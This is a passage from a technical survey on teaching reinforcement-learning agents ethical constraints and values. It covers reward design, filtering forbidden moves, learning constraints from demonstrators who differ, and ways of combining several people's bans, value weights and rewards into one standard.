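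Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the MDP is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward can't rank all policies by a strict order of priority, because the theorem concerns only the policies at the top, and the rest can still be ranked wrongly. At a weight of 7.1, using the bin beats the second policy by about half a percent, so an agent that learns slightly imperfectly could end up not using the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight to change the agent's original reward as little as possible. A designer who cares more about the ethics than the task should choose a larger weight.

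Requiring that an ethical policy exist excludes hard cases, such as Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot, whose norms conflict. The method also needs someone to write the norms down. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider this necessary for norms that an agent must never break, because observing people reveals their habits, which may not be ethical. A designer could supply inferred norms instead, but the theorem would then guarantee only that an optimal agent obeys whatever norms were inferred.

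A later paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extends the approach to several moral values. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the Pac-Man one because each value has its own reward, which allows for different kinds of moral reason. They object that the values have the same order of priority in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases the promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The order also includes the agent's own achievement, which may rank above some moral values, so the agent may sometimes put its task before morality.

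### Which methods can guarantee a hard constraint

Neither form of orchestration can guarantee that a hard constraint is obeyed. The bandit may select the score-maximising policy at any step, and even the constrained policy ate a ghost about once in 33 games. The deliberating agent may be attending to the task when a constraint matters, and the constraints it has learned are only finite penalties.

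Constrained optimisation with a limit of zero on violations and ethical reward design can both guarantee a fully compliant policy, provided that full compliance is possible and the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. In large problems, the agent can rarely find an exactly optimal policy. Neither method protects anyone during training, since the agent learns about penalties by incurring them.

Taking forbidden moves away from the agent is safer, because the restriction applies even while the agent is learning. But the restriction must also cover earlier moves that can make a violation unavoidable. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, used explicit rules to filter a trained Pac-Man agent's moves, forbidding any that could lead to eating a scared ghost. Over 1,000 games, the agent won 91.2% of the time but still ate 0.031 ghosts per game,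 about as many as Noothigattu and colleagues' constrained policy. Sometimes Pac-Man and a ghost reached a capsule together from different directions, and he ate the capsule and then immediately the ghost. At other times, two scared ghosts cornered him, and he could only escape by eating one.

By then it was too late for any filter to help. A reliable filter has to block the earlier moves that can lead to such positions, so it needs the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe, computed for the worst the ghosts might do. A simpler safeguard in Pac-Man is to stay away from the capsules, since ghosts become edible only after the player eats one. This would make the game harder to win, which a designer who wants a guarantee has to accept.

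## Sorting demonstrations from people who differ

Most methods described so far learn from one person, or from several who share a standard. When people's standards differ, fitting one model to all their records can produce a standard that none of them holds. Suppose an observer mixes equal numbers of walks by someone who never enters the garden and by a neighbour who has no objection to it. The neighbour crosses on about two thirds of walks, so a third of the mixed walks go through the garden. A single crossing rules out a hard constraint, so a model fitted to the mixture can't include the strict person's ban. A penalty of 1.38 fits the mixture, but it implies that both people cross on a third of their walks, and on more than 99% of them during the roadworks, when the strict person would still never cross.

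Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that trucks and cars should keep different distances from other vehicles, and that applying one type's limit to the other could cause serious accidents.

The usual remedy is clustering, which groups the records of similar people and fits a model to each group. The designer must decide beforehand which factors may differ between groups, and the algorithm attributes every difference it finds to those factors.

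### Different constraints

Qiao and colleagues' method lets the constraints differ. All the demonstrators have the same known task reward, the designer sets the number of types, and nothing in the data shows which type produced which trajectory. The algorithm keeps a policy and a constraint for each type $z$ and repeats three steps:

1. It runs each type's current policy and trains a density model, a neural network $p_\psi(s,a \mid z)$ that estimates how often type $z$ visits each state-action pair. It then assigns every demonstration $\tau_i$ to the type most likely to have produced it:

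$$z_i = \arg\max_z \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \log p_\psi(s,a \mid z)$$

2. It updates each type's constraint network as Anwar and colleagues do, using only the demonstrations assigned to that type.
3. It trains each type's policy to earn as much reward as possible within that type's constraint, with a bonus for behaving distinctively. To calculate the bonus, the algorithm picks out the step in each demonstration that is most typical of its own type compared with the others. A policy earns more for steps that resemble its own type's distinctive steps and less for steps that resemble another type's.

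The sorting relies on a theorem that no two policies have the same occupancy measure, so people who behave differently must differ somewhere in how often they visit each state and action. Qiao and colleagues score whole trajectories because a single step is often not enough to tell people apart. For example, the strict walker and the neighbour may take the same steps until the first corner.

A whole trajectory may not show which type of person produced it either. The strict walker takes the pavement on 73% of walks and the neighbour on 24%, so the rule assigns every pavement walk to the strict type. It does the same with walks by the long way round. The neighbour's group then contains only garden crossings, and a constraint-learning algorithm could infer from them that the neighbour objects to the pavement. If the observer knows which walks belong to the same person, sorting people is much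 safer than sorting walks, because the neighbour would almost certainly cross the garden at least once in ten walks.

Qiao and colleagues' tests mostly avoid this difficulty because the types of demonstrator behave very differently. On four 7-by-7 grids with two or three types of constraint, methods that fit a single constraint recovered only one of the types. A method that identified types from single steps often failed to reach the destination. Qiao and colleagues' method produced paths close to the demonstrators' for every type.

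They then used simulated robots of two types, one moving forwards and the other backwards, with opposite limits on where they could go. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which each type's policy broke its constraint.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, classifier | 100%, 67% | 33%, 67% | 62%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| One constraint, maximum entropy | 100%, 50% | 0%, 67% | 79%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
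| Types identified from single steps | 25%, 93% | 34%, 37% | 73%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 55%, 28% | 31%, 25% |

Sorting the demonstrations clearly helped, although the swimmer and walker robots still broke their constraints on a quarter to a half of runs, and their results varied a lot between the three training runs. When Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round, later rounds largely corrected the errors. In a preliminary test in motorway traffic, one type of car had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles and the other type at least 40. Under the learned policies, the first type stayed more than 20 metres away and the second mostly stayed more than 40.

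The method's main weakness for ethics is that it assumes everyone has the same task reward. If someone took the long way round for the view, the algorithm would put them in a separate type and explain their route by a constraint against using the pavement.

### Shared constraints, different tastes

Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference. All demonstrators obey the same hard constraints $C$, but each type $k$ has its own reward weights $w_k$, which the algorithm must also learn. The data are again unlabelled, so the probability of a trajectory is an average over the types:

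$$P(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\frac{e^{R_{w_k}(\tau)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\,\mathbb{I}^C(\tau)$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of trajectories that come from type $k$, and the rest of the formula is the maximum entropy model with forbidden states. This is a mixture model. Either the types or the weights would be easy to estimate if the other were known. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for such problems, starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the types and the weights.

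The expectation step keeps the weights and constraints fixed and computes the probability $r_{ik}$ that trajectory $i$ came from type $k$:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{q_k\,P(\tau_i \mid C,w_k)}{\sum_{j} q_j\,P(\tau_i \mid C,w_j)}$$

The maximisation step uses these probabilities to update the shares and the weights:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ik}, \qquad \nabla_{w_k}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ik}\big(\phi(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{P(\tau \mid C,w_k)}[\phi(\tau)]\big)$$

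The second formula is the usual difference between observed and expected features, but each trajectory counts towards a type in proportion to $r_{ik}$. A trajectory that could have come from either type therefore contributes to both, whereas Qiao and colleagues' method assigns it entirely to one.

The algorithm then updates the shared constraints with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search. The candidates for a ban are the states that no demonstrator of any type visited, and each ban is scored here by how likely it makes the trajectories of all the types together.

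For example, suppose a hurried walker and a scenic walker both stay out of the garden. The hurried walker takes the pavement on 73% of walks. The scenic walker considers the view on the long way worth two minutes, and takes that route on 73% of walks. If each walker accounts for half the data, a walk by the long way has a 0.73 probability of coming from the scenic walker. Banning the garden raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.79 per walk, far above the stopping threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one of their tests.

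Their demonstrators crossed a small grid of grass, rocks, water and plain tiles from one corner to the opposite one. One type liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. The algorithm learned both preferences and found the water tiles from ten trajectories of each type, shuffled together without labels. It also banned several harmless tiles that neither type had visited. Both types had the same start and goal, so neither had much reason to visit the other two corners, whatever terrain it preferred. Demonstrators with different destinations, as in Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, would have provided better evidence.

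On a 5-by-5 grid, the new method inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong tile out of 25. The error was 0.25 (about six tiles) for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 (nine tiles) for Anwar and colleagues' method.

An ablation in the appendix suggests that this improvement does not come from the clustering. Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm on 50 random sets of mixed demonstrations, once with two types and once with one.

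| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error (standard deviation) | 0.0267 (0.0376) | 0.0233 (0.0324) |
| Share of inferred bans that were real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real bans found | 0.935 | 0.955 |

The difference in constraint error is about a tenth of the standard deviation. On a grid of 25 tiles, that would be one wrong tile in about twelve runs. The version with one type roughly matches the headline figure, so nearly all of the advantage over the older methods must come from something else. One likely source is that the new method learns the reward weights, while the older methods take a single reward as given. Shah and colleagues report that using two types slightly improved the overall fit to the demonstrations.

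The walking example suggests why clustering made so little difference. A model with one type of walker, who considers the view worth one minute, also predicts that half of the walks take the pavement and half take the long way. Under that model, banning the garden gains 0.86 per walk, so the algorithm finds the ban just as easily. If nobody breaks a constraint, its effects are visible without knowing which type of person gave each demonstration. Clustering could matter more when tastes differ so much that no single set of weights roughly fits everyone.

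This method confuses tastes with principles in a different way, by treating personal principles as preferences. It finds only prohibitions that every demonstrator obeys, so the neighbour's first walk through the garden would rule out a ban on entering it. The strict walker's refusal could then appear only as a strong dislike in the weights for that walker's type, and only if the designer had included the garden as a feature.

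### Shared meanings, different value weights

A group may also agree on what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume this in their 2026 paper on learning the value systems of societies. In their model, everybody shares one grounding for each value, and each cluster has its own value weights. The data are mainly comparisons of trajectories rather than demonstrations. Each person says which of two trajectories agrees better with each value and which they prefer overall.

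The paper measures the quality of a clustering in three ways. Coherence is the share of people's judgements about individual values that the shared grounding reproduces, averaged over people. Representativeness is the share of a person's overall preferences that their cluster's weights reproduce, also averaged over people. Conciseness measures how different the clusters are, using the two that are most alike. If $d_j(W)$ is the share of person $j$'s comparisons that weights $W$ get wrong, $\beta(j)$ is the cluster of person $j$, and $d(W,W')$ is the share of all comparisons on which two sets of weights disagree, then

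$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j\big(W_{\beta(j)}\big), \qquad \text{conciseness} = \min_{l \ne l'} d(W_l, W_{l'})$$

where $J$ is the set of people. For instance, if two clusters disagree on 30 comparisons out of 100 and no other pair is closer, conciseness is 0.3. Giving everybody a cluster of their own would maximise representativeness, but some clusters would then be nearly identical, and conciseness would fall towards zero. The algorithm looks for the most coherent grounding and, given that grounding, for the clustering with the lowest value of

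$$\Gamma = \frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

The denominator lies between 1 and 2, so this score depends much more on representing people accurately than on keeping the clusters distinct. A fall in conciseness from 0.163 to 0.049 raises the score by only 11%, which a small reduction in errors would offset.

The algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons. It assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce their preferences, adjusts the groundings and weights to fit the new clusters better, and repeats. It penalises errors in the groundings more heavily over time, so that it doesn't distort the meaning of the values to fit people's overall preferences better. Because this process can stop improving before it finds the best clustering, the algorithm keeps several candidate clusterings and occasionally adds or removes a cluster at random. It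 also merges clusters whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

Once the fit is good enough, the algorithm trains one neural network that takes a set of weights as input and produces a policy for those weights. At regular intervals, some of the people compare trajectories from the current policies, and the algorithm uses their answers to update the groundings and clusters. Without these extra comparisons, the learned rewards led to incompetent policies in both tests, even though the clusters had represented 91.5% of preferences in one of them.

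One test used the firefighter problem described earlier, with 15 simulated people who held five sets of value weights. The other used 28 simulated people with 14 sets of weights, who judged a car's trips by whether it reached its destination, respected pedestrians and avoided bumpy roads. The comparison method also learns from preferences between trajectories but doesn't form clusters, so the researchers assigned each person the best-fitting weights from an evenly spaced range.

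| Test | Method | Clusters found in ten runs | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, 5 true value systems | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 4 or 5 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters, 5 true value systems | Comparison method | 2 to 4 | 0.922 |
| Car, 14 true value systems | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 4 to 6 | 0.908 |
| Car, 14 true value systems | Comparison method | 5 to 9 | 0.890 |

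The improvement is clear for the firefighters and modest for the car, where each method had a standard deviation of 0.013 across the ten runs. In the car test, the shared grounding reproduced only 75% of people's judgements about comfort, so some of the errors in representing people probably come from the grounding rather than the clustering.

The amount of feedback required would be a serious obstacle with real people. In each of the firefighter test's 400 rounds, the algorithm asked 11 of the 15 people to compare 300 pairs of trajectories each. The total was 1.32 million comparisons, an average of 88,000 per person. Each comparison required a judgement on every value and an overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

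### How many types of people are there?

Qiao and colleagues leave the number of types to the designer, as do Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues note that their algorithm may force different behaviours into one distorted reward if there are too few types, or split a single behaviour into redundant clusters if there are too many. They suggest using a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that infers the number of clusters from the data.

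Fit alone can't determine the number of clusters, because an extra cluster can always match the old fit and usually improves it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) saw this with real data in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They applied an earlier version of their algorithm to 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two train journeys nine times. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. The researchers tried several limits from 2 to 12 clusters, and the algorithm always used as many as the limit allowed.

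A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the travellers' choices, two reproduced 81.5% and three reproduced 84.5%. Using three instead of one reproduced one more choice for every three travellers. The score meant to balance accuracy against distinctness favoured two clusters, but the researchers chose three because the gain in accuracy was more noticeable. That choice is defensible, but it shows how much still depends on their judgement.

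| Cluster | Travellers | Main weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | about 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | about 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The clusters seem to reflect real differences. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but only 9% of the whole sample, and the share of shopping trips in the cost cluster was almost twice the average, although the algorithm had no information about trip purpose. But this also weakens the case for calling the clusters value systems, because the same person might be in a hurry on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket on a shopping trip without any change in values.

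The comfort label is doubtful too. The researchers defined one journey as more comfortable than another if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where these two criteria didn't agree, the algorithm could rate either journey as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it fitted these ratings to the travellers' choices, which would explain why comfort received nearly all the weight in the model with one value system.

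### Minorities inside larger clusters

That single value system gives no weight to cost, although about one traveller in ten seems to choose mainly by price. Averaging over people can easily hide this kind of error. If a cluster's weights were right about 27 people in a group of 28 but no better than chance for the other person, representativeness would still be 0.982.

Similarly, in the car test, 14 sets of weights ended up in four to six clusters, which put many people in a cluster with others whose weights were different. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that many different weights lead to almost the same preferences, in which case merging them does little harm. Researchers can't tell from the average whether the remaining errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on a few people, but they could check by also reporting the score of the worst-represented person.

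Merging does more damage when a small group has a hard constraint. If two people who never enter the garden are clustered with twenty who do, the others' crossings remove the ban from the cluster's constraints entirely. A soft constraint would instead shrink to a small penalty. A strict minority's constraint is kept only if the algorithm allows enough clusters and the minority's behaviour is distinctive enough to form one.

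### One policy for each cluster

After sorting people into clusters, a designer could merge the results into one policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this for language models, but they keep a separate policy for each cluster. Separate policies make sense when each person has their own machine. The strict walker's robot can stay out of the garden while the neighbour's robot crosses it, and neither person has to accept a compromise such as crossing on a third of trips.

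Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024) observe in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies* that products such as self-driving cars and automatic insulin systems need lengthy safety reviews, which makes a policy for every user impractical. They allow only $k$ policies for $n$ people with known rewards, and look for the policies and assignments that maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the policy that scores highest on that person's reward and improving each policy for the people assigned to it. They prove that the total never falls and that the process reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best possible result. In simulations, even a few policies gave users a useful degree of personalisation.

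This approach groups people by the policy that serves them best, not by how similar they are. It avoids a problem in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' results, where two clusters with different weights sometimes had the same policy, so separating them made no practical difference to users.

The budget can affect a minority in surprising ways. Suppose 100 people need errands done. Sixty want only speed, thirty value the view on the long way at three minutes, and ten have a penalty of 3 for entering the garden. The table shows the best choice of routes for each budget, with everyone's rewards measured in minutes.

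| Policies | Routes | Total reward | Route for the ten objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garden | −230 | Garden |
| 2 | Garden, long way | −190 | Long way |
| 3 | Garden, long way, pavement | −180 | Pavement |

With one policy, the objectors' robot enters the garden on every trip. A second policy, introduced mainly for the people who like the view, also gives the objectors a route they can accept. The third policy adds only 10 to the total, so a designer might well decide it isn't worth another safety review. Ivanov and Ben-Porat warn that maximising the total may distribute rewards unfairly, and mention egalitarian welfare, which favours the worst off, as a possible alternative.

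Separate policies work better for tastes than for ethical constraints, because the person a constraint protects may not be one of the users. The garden's owner gains little if the strict walker's robot stays out but the neighbour's robot crosses every day. A cluster of drivers who follow too closely would get a policy that endangers other people on the road. A designer can avoid this by enforcing the same constraints in every policy and letting only the tastes vary, as Shah and colleagues' model does. They suggest applying it to cancer treatment, where all patients have the same toxicity limits, but some want to live as long as possible and others care more about their quality of life. But their algorithm finds only the prohibitions that everyone already obeys. If some people walk through the garden and others object, someone still has to decide whether the ban should apply to all of them.

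A separate policy for each cluster is also impossible when people from different clusters share a machine. If the strict walker and the neighbour send the same robot to the shop, the robot needs one policy on the garden, even if an algorithm has sorted their walks accurately.

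## Combining constraints, value weights and rewards into one standard

The strict walker and the neighbour share a robot, so they need one standard for it. A group can set such a standard by voting on bans, averaging value weights or adding up rewards. It can also skip the individual standards and learn a single one from everybody's walks together.

The right way to combine individual results depends partly on why they differ. If ten people hold the same principle but the algorithm makes a different mistake about each, combining the results cancels many of the mistakes. If the people really disagree, there is no shared principle to recover, and any method of combining their views favours some of them over others.

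### Counting votes on bans

Once the algorithm has inferred a list of forbidden places for each person, the group can forbid what anyone forbids, what everyone forbids, or what more than half forbid. Suppose ten people forbid the same places. For each person independently, the algorithm has a 90% chance of listing each place they forbid and a 5% chance of wrongly listing each harmless place.

| The group forbids what | Harmless place forbidden | Real ban kept |
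|---|---|---|
| anyone forbids | 40% | almost 100% |
| everyone forbids | almost 0% | 35% |
| more than half forbid | almost 0% | 99.8% |

Majority voting is clearly best here, but it helps much less if the algorithm makes the same mistake about everyone, which can easily happen with places that nobody had a reason to visit.

When people disagree, forbidding whatever anyone forbids gives each person a veto, so the strict walker can keep the robot out of the garden for everybody. Forbidding only what everyone forbids lets the neighbour lift that ban alone. Majority voting can forbid every option. Suppose a robot trespasses if it takes the garden route, gets in the way of wheelchair users if it takes the pavement, and disturbs nesting birds if it goes the long way round. If each of three people accepts a different one of these routes and rejects the other two, a majority rejects every route.

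| | Garden | Pavement | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Second person | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Third person | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Majority | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Two of the three people forbid each route, so a majority vote forbids all three and the robot can't leave the house, even though each person allows one route. Forbidding every route that at least one person forbids has the same result. Forbidding only the routes that everyone forbids leaves all three open, including the garden, which two people forbid.

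This is a problem in judgement aggregation, the study of how groups can form yes-or-no judgements on connected questions. Here the questions are connected because the robot needs at least one open route. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected in certain ways, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all people alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question.

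A high enough threshold for bans avoids the deadlock. With $k$ routes, each person forbids at most $k-1$ of them, so the group can't forbid them all if every ban needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the people. That is more than two thirds for three routes and more than 90% for ten. On a real map with thousands of routes, the threshold is close to unanimity, so a few people could block almost any ban.

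The result also depends on whether the group votes on places or on routes. For example, a robot's shortcut might pass a playground, a cemetery and a hospital entrance, with each of three people objecting to a different one. A vote on places would allow the shortcut, because two of the three people accept each place, but a vote on routes would unanimously forbid it, because each person thinks it is wrong to pass one of the places along the way.

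Absolute principles can also contradict each other. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines one person who thinks that excessive pollution is always forbidden and another who thinks it is always forbidden to stop people driving as they like. An AI system that measured these views could find them both infinitely strong and opposed. The designer could limit every view to finite strength, but Baum notes that this distorts the views of people who hold absolute principles.

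### Averaging value weights

Value weights are easier to combine, since a group can settle on a number between the individual ones. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, choose the result that is closest to everyone's views according to a distance called the $p$-norm. For the weight on a single value, this means finding the $x$ that gives

$$\min_x \Big(\sum_i k_i\,|w_i - x|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

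Here $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight, $k_i$ is that person's influence, and $p$ is a number of at least 1 that sets how much large differences count. The table shows the result for three people with equal influence and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| $p$ | Group weight | Distance from 0.2 | Distance from 0.3 | Distance from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (median) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.467 (mean) | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.433 |
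| infinite | 0.55 (midpoint) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian because it minimises the total distance. It favours the majority, and the third person could have any weight above 0.3 without changing the result. With $p=2$, everyone has some effect on the result. They call an infinite $p$ egalitarian because it minimises the largest distance. It favours the person furthest from the rest. The person in the middle then has no effect, and adding a hundred more people with weights of 0.3 would not change the result.

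The egalitarian choice, an infinite $p$, is also the most sensitive to inference errors. If the third person's true weight is 0.6 and the algorithm has overestimated it, the group weight is too high by 0.15 with an infinite $p$ and by 0.1 with $p=2$, but is correct with $p=1$. Errors of this size are realistic, since some of the weights that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred from simulated drivers were off by more than 0.2.

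Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with the European Values Study, a survey of attitudes, using 34 countries in place of people. The two values are religiosity and permissiveness, and a country's weight on religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important. If all countries have equal influence, the combined weight on religiosity is 0.504 for $p=1$ and 0.580 for an infinite $p$. If influence is proportional to population, the weight for $p=1$ falls to 0.444, which puts permissiveness ahead. The weight for an infinite $p$ stays the same because it is the midpoint between the highest weight, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22, wherever the other 32 countries fall between them. These shares are a crude substitute for people's own value weights, since a share of 0.94 doesn't mean that anyone in Georgia gives religiosity a weight of 0.94.

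With three or more values, the majority paradox can return. The method records how strongly each person prefers each value to each of the others, and combines these preferences separately for each pair of values. Suppose one person ranks safety above privacy above speed, another ranks privacy above speed above safety, and a third ranks speed above safety above privacy. For any finite $p$, the group then prefers safety to privacy, privacy to speed, and speed to safety, so a robot has no order of priority to follow. With an infinite $p$, the group is indifferent between all three. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, point out that Lera-Leri and colleagues didn't study the formal properties of their method.

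The method also averages people's interpretations of each value, which Abia and colleagues recommend only when the interpretations differ slightly. In their example, two people both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If they score gun ownership 1 and −1, the average is 0. The group's standard then ranks security first but gives gun ownership a neutral score, which represents neither person's view.

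Averaging people's weights can also lead to a decision that most of them would reject. If three people have penalties of 0.5, 0.5 and 3 for entering the garden, the mean is 1.33. Crossing saves one minute, so the robot takes the pavement, although two of the three would have it cross. Abia and colleagues suggest instead choosing the standard whose decisions are closest to those that people's own value systems would produce. This seems a better aim for a robot, because its decisions affect people directly.

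### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody. For example, none of the three people above has a weight of 0.467 or 0.55. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person has a limit on how far another person's value system may be from their own. The algorithm links two people if the distance between their value systems is within both their limits. It then repeatedly moves each person's value system towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards their original one. It adds and removes links as the distances change, until each linked group settles on one value system.

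The researchers tested this method on 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. They set everyone's limit from the distances between participants instead of asking people how far they would move. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser limits produced eight groups, three groups and one group. With eight groups, one group ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among six options, and another ranked it last.

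Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that participants were closer to their group's agreement than to the $p$-norm results, except that the egalitarian version had a narrower spread in one comparison. This is an expected benefit of splitting people into similar groups. But splitting doesn't help people who share a robot. A municipality may also need a single energy plan, although the paper suggests different policies for different areas.

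Within a group, the method favours people with extreme weights. The agreement maximises the sum of everyone's utility, where person $i$'s utility for a set of group weights $x$ is

$$u_i(x) = -\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - w_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}\right)^2$$

and $w_{ij}$ is that person's weight on value $j$. The idea is that people are less willing to compromise on the values they care about most. But as a weight approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0, and the person's pull on the group becomes enormous. If there are two values and the people with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on the first form one group, they settle on 0.71. This is well above even the egalitarian result of 0.55, so single-minded people gain influence at the expense of people with balanced views.

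### Adding up rewards

Rewards seem to offer more than bans or rankings because they include how much each person stands to gain or lose. Baum quotes a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak one held by 60%. As Baum points out, this requires comparing the strength of different people's views. Adding up rewards makes that comparison automatically, but the comparison is valid only if everyone's rewards are in the same units, and behaviour doesn't determine the units.

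If one person scores two options 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 0.6, the totals are 1 and 0.6, so the first option wins. Doubling the second person's scores to 0 and 1.2 makes the second option win, even though someone who always picks their favourite would behave the same with either set of scores.

The maximum entropy model does distinguish between the two sets of scores. It predicts that the second person picks their favourite 65% of the time with the original scores and 77% with the doubled ones. But the model can't separate caring more from choosing more carefully, so a person who chooses twice as carefully counts twice as much in the total.

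Potential shaping, the other ambiguity in learned rewards, does less harm. The sum of several shaping terms is itself a shaping term, so its presence in the combined reward doesn't change the best policy as long as the transitions stay the same.

Hard constraints make the scale problem worse, because only regularisation keeps the penalty finite for someone who never enters the garden. The strength of regularisation can then decide whether one person's principle outweighs everyone's convenience. Suppose the strict walker shares a robot with 20 neighbours, and all 21 of them value a minute at 1. Each crossing adds 21 to the total and subtracts the strict walker's penalty. The robot crosses on every trip if regularisation limits the penalty to 10, but never crosses if the limit is 100.

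Rescaling each person's rewards so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0 makes the two options above tie, whatever units the second person's scores were in. But the result then depends on which other options are available. If there is a third option that the first person scores at 0 and the second at −5.4, the second person's rescaled scores become 0.9, 1 and 0, and the first option wins by 1.9 to 1, although nobody wants the third one. Rescaling also gives the same weight to someone with a mild preference as to someone with a lot at stake. Voting rules that use only people's rankings of policies avoid the problem of units.

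### Learning from everybody's demonstrations at once

An algorithm can also treat all the demonstrations as if they came from one person. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, prove that this works when the demonstrators are like-minded, meaning that each person's reward weights are a random variation on the same underlying weights $w^\star$:

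$$w_i = w^\star + \eta_i$$

Each person's noise $\eta_i$ is an independent draw from the same distribution, and each person acts optimally for their own weights. The justification is the philosopher John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar. Speakers share a grammar but make mistakes because of distraction or poor memory, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow only approximately.

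The benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one of the $n$ people at random for each run and does what that person would do. The algorithm sees one trajectory of $L$ steps from each person and looks for a policy with the same feature expectations as the average trajectory. Maximum entropy IRL does this, as does Abbeel and Ng's method. Such a policy therefore has nearly the same return as the mixture under $w^\star$. If the features match to within $\epsilon/3$, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

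$$n \ge \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L \ge \log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The features must lie between −1 and 1, and $w^\star$ must have a length of at most 1. With two features and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return can't exceed about 14. An error of at most 1 with 95% confidence then requires about 53,000 people and 36 steps from each. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer people were enough in the experiments.

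Matching the mixture is useful only if the mixture itself is good. Each person's policy $\pi_i$ is at least as good for their own weights as $\pi^\star$, the best policy under $w^\star$. It follows that

$$w^\star \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^\star) - \mu(\pi_i)\big) \;\le\; \eta_i \cdot \big(\mu(\pi_i) - \mu(\pi^\star)\big)$$

The left side is how far the person falls short of the best policy, and the right side is small when the noise is small. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected shortfall of the mixture grows at most in proportion to $d\sigma$. Adding more people doesn't reduce the shortfall, because the mixture includes their mistakes too.

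In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with three policies in which exactly a third of people prefer each one, regardless of which is best, so even unlimited data can't show which one to choose.

An algorithm can sometimes do better when there is only one decision to make. In one set of tests, a balanced option scored 1 on each of two features, and each of two lopsided options scored 2 on one feature and $-\delta$ on the other, where $\delta$ is now a positive number that the researchers varied. The true weights were equal, so the balanced option was best. But noise made most people favour one feature, so few of them chose the balanced option when $\delta$ was small. The algorithm found the weights that best explained the choices of 500 simulated people, and used them to identify the best option almost every time, even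 in many cases where the most popular option was wrong. This was possible only because the algorithm modelled people's differences as normally distributed noise.

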